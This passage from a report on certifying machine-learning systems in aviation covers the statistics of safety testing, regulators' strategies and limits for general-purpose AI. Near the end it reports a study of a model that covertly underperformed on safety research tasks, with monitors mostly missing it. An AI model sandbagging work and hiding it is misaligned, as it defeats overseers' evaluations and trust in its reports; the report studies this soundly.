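Dmitriev and colleagues make the existing standards work for a DAL D function like this one by moving training out of the software process. System engineers write requirements in ordinary language and train the network, then hand it to the programmers as a finished design. The network replaces the low-level requirements, the most detailed ones, from which programmers write code. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, provides a precedent because it lets engineers produce a mathematical model at system level for programmers to turn into software.

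None of DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements apply at DAL D, including the several that a network would fail, such as traceability. Developers still have to test the finished program against the ordinary-language requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs, but they can do that for a network as for any other program.

The argument works as a reading of the standards, but it avoids the difficult objectives only because DAL D omits them, so it offers nothing for DAL C. It also assumes that engineers can write adequate requirements in words, which is plausible for an altitude calculator but much less so for a camera. Whether to store the weights in a separate parameter file remains unsettled. Dmitriev and colleagues advise against it, because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, but the helicopter team later did it anyway.

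The Collins case only partly supports the argument. The FAA did work within its existing process, as Dmitriev and colleagues said a regulator could, but the agreed evidence included the training data and the training procedure, which DO-178C does not cover. A DAL D applicant should therefore expect to supply more than the existing standards require, though perhaps much less than the full draft would require.

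### What each strategy gains and risks

EASA's approach gives small and large companies the same list of objectives before they start designing. But EASA risks fixing general rules before anyone has much experience with learned systems in service. The FAA makes this point in its roadmap, where it doubts that a single guideline could define the right evidence for every application.

The FAA's approach produces evidence from actual products, but each issue paper applies to only one project. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. Experience with altitude advice may also be of little help in assessing more critical functions. The FAA's strategy is to turn single cases into general guidance, but it has yet to show that it can, and the planned policy documents are still missing two years later.

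A bill before the U.S. Congress would give the FAA a stronger reason to adopt the committee's standard. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the bipartisan bill, which would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers. The bill's text also calls for stable policy and for using industry consensus standards as means of compliance as much as possible, though it leaves the final decision to the FAA. Congress was still considering the bill in August 2026.

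Bezzecchi and colleagues make four proposals for bringing the two systems together. The most important is for both agencies to accept the finished standard, the FAA through an advisory circular and EASA through its means of compliance. That would help most if neither agency added many requirements of its own, but the FAA is likely to add its six characteristics and EASA its bound on generalisation. These overlap enough that one well-planned set of tests could cover much of both.

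The second proposal is for each agency to accept the other's findings on AI systems where it can, under the existing US–EU safety agreement. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, also wants mutual recognition and warns regulators against acting alone. The third is for the agencies to publish clearer interim guidance on common uses, while companies design their learned components to meet the stricter of the two sets of requirements. Designing to the stricter set would cost companies more at first but could save them from doing the work twice.

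Joint pilot projects, the last proposal, could start before the standard is finished. Recommended Cruise Level would be a good candidate because Collins has already assembled the evidence, and a review by EASA would show which of EASA's objectives the FAA's agreement leaves unmet.

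## How far can this evidence show that a learned system is safe?

Test results are the most direct evidence about a learned system, but they support weaker claims than most people expect. Suppose engineers run a finished model on *n* inputs and it makes no dangerous mistake. They want to claim that its chance of failing on any one input is below some figure *p*. If the true chance were exactly *p*, the model would pass one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with that probability multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, engineers need enough tests that a model this bad would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

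```
(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 474,000. A claim of less than one failure in a billion requires three billion tests without a failure. If each test is an hour of flight, 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to complete them. The helicopter weight estimator had 2,110 test samples, so even passing every one would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 700.

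The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 300,000 frames in less than three hours, so they could all come from one sunny afternoon. The faulty height-difference network would also pass a million tests if the first aircraft were higher in all of them.

### What aviation's probability targets cover

For large airplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the highest acceptable probability per flight hour for each severity of failure. The last column below applies the 3/*p* rule to those limits.

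| Severity | Usual DAL | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The draft standard goes no higher than DAL C, which is roughly the limit of what testing alone can practically support. A determined company might gather 300,000 hours of recorded flight data, but almost no project could gather 30 million.

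Nobody tests conventional software for that long either. In practice the targets apply to random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out, while DALs address development errors. Daniels (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes ARP4754B as saying that the two methods "in general, are not related and complement each other". In the same thread M. Ellims reported FAA advice to give software a failure rate of zero when calculating failure probabilities, because nobody can estimate the real rate reliably. EASA explained in a reply to Airbus that, for development errors, it converts a target such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as DAL A.

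Ladkin (2024) objected in the same thread that the US regulation itself isn't limited to hardware. Treating software separately is an accepted way to comply with the regulation, but it isn't required. A regulator could therefore ask for a machine learning model's failure rate.

Other industries have been more willing to use statistics to assess software. Daniels and Tudor note in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing. But the standard also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

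### Is a model's mistake a random failure?

A frozen model that gets an image wrong will get the identical image wrong every time, so the mistake looks like a software error. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs of such models are "neither random nor unpredictable". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French-Canadian research programme, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". Both can be right, because chance affects training, where two runs may produce different weights, but not the arithmetic once the weights are frozen.

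A model whose mistakes are all repeatable still has a failure rate in service, because nobody controls which inputs it receives. If it always fails to detect the runway in thick fog, how often it fails depends on how often there is fog. The same is true of ordinary software, and engineers were arguing about software failure rates long before machine learning.

A learned model can give a wrong answer even when everyone has done their job properly, whereas a wrong answer from a conventional program usually means that somebody made a mistake, which a programmer can find and correct. Delseny and colleagues give three reasons: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer exactly, the training data are only a sample, and training may stop short of the best possible weights. Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, concludes that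 looking for failures in the way ARP4761 does is not enough, and that engineers also have to assess the weaknesses of an algorithm that is working as designed.

The committee has had trouble with this question. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center whose work contributed to the draft, asked the System Safety mailing list about it in August 2023. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that the topic was already controversial and that opinions divided much as they do over conventional software. Pai also thought EASA was contradicting itself by accepting failure rates for models but not for software. The list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) shows no reply under that subject line that month.

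Two years later, SAE International and EUROCAE's slides on Draft 7 contained both views. According to one line, a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, though a qualified model may have open problems on record. Another describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

The two lines are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets a stated error rate, but this changes what the word means. In a conventional program, a known wrong answer is a defect that someone must fix or justify, whereas a model allowed to miss one image in ten can miss a particular image and still be correct. Much then depends on where the one-in-ten figure came from.

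### From a safety target to a permitted error rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive such a figure from the safety assessment. Its example, adapted from an earlier study, is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a No Entry sign. A camera feeds images to a neural network, and a simple rule combines the network's outputs over 12 images.

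At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. If the network first has to detect the sign at 85 metres, that leaves the system little more than a second to decide.

A missed warning counts as minor because the pilot is also watching for signs. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to divide the corresponding limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour among the parts of the system. The network and its supporting code may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

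The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so the system misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more. With a 10% chance of failure on each image, and independent failures, the probability of a missed sign is:

```
sum over i = 7 to 12 of  C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12 − i)  ≈  0.00005
```

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. The result is one missed sign in 20,000, well within the budget. An error rate of about 12.4% per image would use up the whole budget, so Pai requires a rate of no more than 10% on the test data.

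However, the images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Consecutive pictures of a dirty sign look almost the same, and a network that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the others. In the extreme case, the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none. It could then satisfy the 10% limit per image and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

Pai replies that the independence assumption is only for setting the requirements, and that developers must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated images. This defence is reasonable, but it means that good per-image results cannot replace tests of whole approaches to a sign. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. If a missed warning were classed as a major failure, the allowed miss rate would fall about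 a hundredfold, and the number of approaches needed would rise to about 1.5 million.

Pai also works out how many samples developers need to measure the per-image error rate. The margin between 10% and 12.4% is narrow, so the measurement has to be precise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that a measured rate is far from the true one:

```
n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2 × ε²)
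```

Pai allows an error ε of 0.012, half the margin, and a probability δ of one in 1,000 that the measurement is off by more. With these values, the inequality requires 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of data and other methods might need fewer.

The example is still simplified: it omits false alarms and assumes that nothing else at the airport could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Pai says that omitting false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic, and leaves a full validation of the method to future work. Even so, a regulator who doubts the 10% can trace it back to the fault tree and the pilot's reaction time.

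### What a generalisation bound can promise

Engineers can use Hoeffding's inequality to provide the generalisation bound that EASA asks for in objective LM-04, as long as they fix the model before they look at the test data. They cannot apply it in the same way to training data, because training selected the model for doing well on those examples.

One solution is to use enough samples for the inequality to hold for every model that training could have produced, but the number required quickly becomes impractical. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and allowing for all of them raises the requirement from Pai's 26,393 samples to about 77 billion.

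Researchers have looked for tighter bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. MLEAP, a two-year project carried out for EASA with European Union funding, examined such bounds. Its final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), warns that developers often misunderstand generalisation bounds and that some measures based on the size of the weights "negatively correlate with generalisation", meaning that a better score tends to go with worse performance on new data. An applicant who used such a measure to choose between two models could choose the worse one.

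Tests on fresh data are a safer basis for a bound, but the data must represent real operating conditions. Galibert and colleagues tried methods for checking this on three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. They found the results encouraging, but an applicant cannot yet show that a data set is representative enough just by running a tool.

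How much evidence is enough also remains open. Agogino and colleagues list what a developer should supply, from requirements and data to tests of the installed model, but deliberately don't specify how much each level of criticality needs. The draft standard has no service record comparable to the decades that conventional software has under DO-178C and its predecessors, so there is good reason to begin with less critical functions.

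### How other safety standards handle the problem

Road vehicle engineers face the same gap between test results and safety. In the 2024 mailing-list thread that Daniels joined, Philip Koopman, the main author of the self-driving vehicle standard UL 4600, pointed out that there are so many cars, driven for so many hours, that even very rare failures would happen often. But a car crash usually kills fewer people than an airliner crash, so aviation's limits don't apply directly to cars.

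Under UL 4600, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim of safety to its evidence. The standard lists many hazards and topics the argument must address, but largely leaves the choice of engineering methods to the company. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in production road vehicles more generally, including driver assistance. It adds an AI life cycle to the existing car safety standards and also calls for an assurance argument. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through six stages, from safety requirements to deployment, with an argument template for each.

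| Document | Scope | Main product | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standard | Frozen, supervised models in aviation, up to DAL C | Evidence for a list of objectives | Aviation regulator, before approval |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | Life cycle evidence and an assurance argument | Depends on national rules and customers |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles | Safety case for the whole product | Independent assessor |
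| AMLAS | Machine learning components in autonomous systems | Safety case for the component | Whoever must accept the whole system |

ISO/PAS 8800 also treats insufficient outputs as a source of risk alongside systematic errors and random hardware faults, so a model's mistakes need not count as either random or systematic. This fits Zeller's point that algorithms can work as designed and still not be good enough. The committee could usefully adopt the same distinction.

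Kaakai and colleagues included UL 4600 and AMLAS in their 2022 comparison, but they used the committee's own objectives as the benchmark, which puts argument-based methods at a disadvantage. A safety case might require equally strong evidence without listing the same steps.

A list of objectives is easier to audit than a safety case and helps assessors treat applicants more equally. But a developer can meet every objective without explaining why the results make the aircraft safe enough. A safety case requires that explanation, though a company can write a persuasive case around weak evidence, so the assessor needs considerable expertise. The Overarching Properties, which GE used for its runway alignment system, bring a similar kind of argument into aviation.

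A safety argument still needs a numerical threshold for acceptable performance. Pai reviews car research in which engineers argue that a pedestrian detector achieves its required performance as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. According to Pai, this work does not adequately explain how to derive the required performance from the whole vehicle's safety objectives.

The biggest practical difference between aircraft and cars is who can block a design. EASA or the FAA must approve an aircraft design before it enters service. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and following UL 4600 is generally voluntary. An independent assessor can criticise a safety case but usually has no legal power to keep the vehicle off the road.

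### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The committee's approach assumes a stated function, a bounded domain, a frozen model and tests that represent how the system will be used. General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and agents that carry out computer tasks, make most of these assumptions hard to meet.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) draws a similar contrast between older and newer autonomous machines. Driverless trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway have good safety records, but they run in a controlled environment, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals manage traffic. Self-driving cars and robots that work beside people face much harder conditions. General-purpose AI is harder still to assess, because its users decide what it is for. A hazard assessment begins with a list of functions, and nobody can write a complete list for a system that may summarise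 a letter and then edit a company's software.

Aviation safety assessment deals mainly with failures and errors, so it gives limited evidence about deliberate misuse. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, pointed out that concerns about AI include its use to cause harm, for example in autonomous weapons. The draft leaves even information security for later.

The assumption that the model is frozen is more realistic. Developers usually fix a model's weights for each release, so testers can examine a model that doesn't change. But companies often release new versions and may connect the same model to new tools, which changes the effects a mistake can have. The FAA's roadmap would require new safety assurance each time.

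The assumption that tests represent real operation is the hardest to keep. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as AI capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

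OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. It also said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. The result shows that changing how a task is described can reduce measured performance by more than a third, but not that the model behaves differently whenever someone tests it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

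This is a serious problem for the 3/*p* rule. A company could run 300,000 tests with one description of the work and learn little about how the model performs with another. Models used in aircraft have hidden weaknesses too, but the network that estimates a helicopter's weight receives only 14 flight measurements, none of which describes the purpose of the flight. Engineers can list the conditions that might affect this network and sample from them, but nobody knows which differences in wording matter for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language.

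Some of aviation's methods don't depend on these assumptions. A company can keep records of where its training data came from, which version of the model it tested and whether test questions had leaked into training. Without such records, an investigator may be unable to find out why a system failed, though the records don't prove that it is safe. Independent approval is also useful whatever the technology, because a developer under pressure to release a product has a conflict of interest and shouldn't be the only judge of whether the evidence is good enough.

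Companies can restore some of the missing assumptions by building narrower products. A general-purpose model used only to sort maintenance reports into fixed categories has a stated function, and its developer can collect representative reports to test it on. The developer would still need to restrict the model's inputs and outputs and repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changed.

Matching the rigour of development to the severity of the hazard also makes sense for any technology, but AI companies may not like the results. If the developer of a general-purpose system cannot rule out a catastrophic failure, the system would be assigned DAL A under aviation's approach. The committee has no agreed guidance for that level, even for a model with a single, well-defined task.
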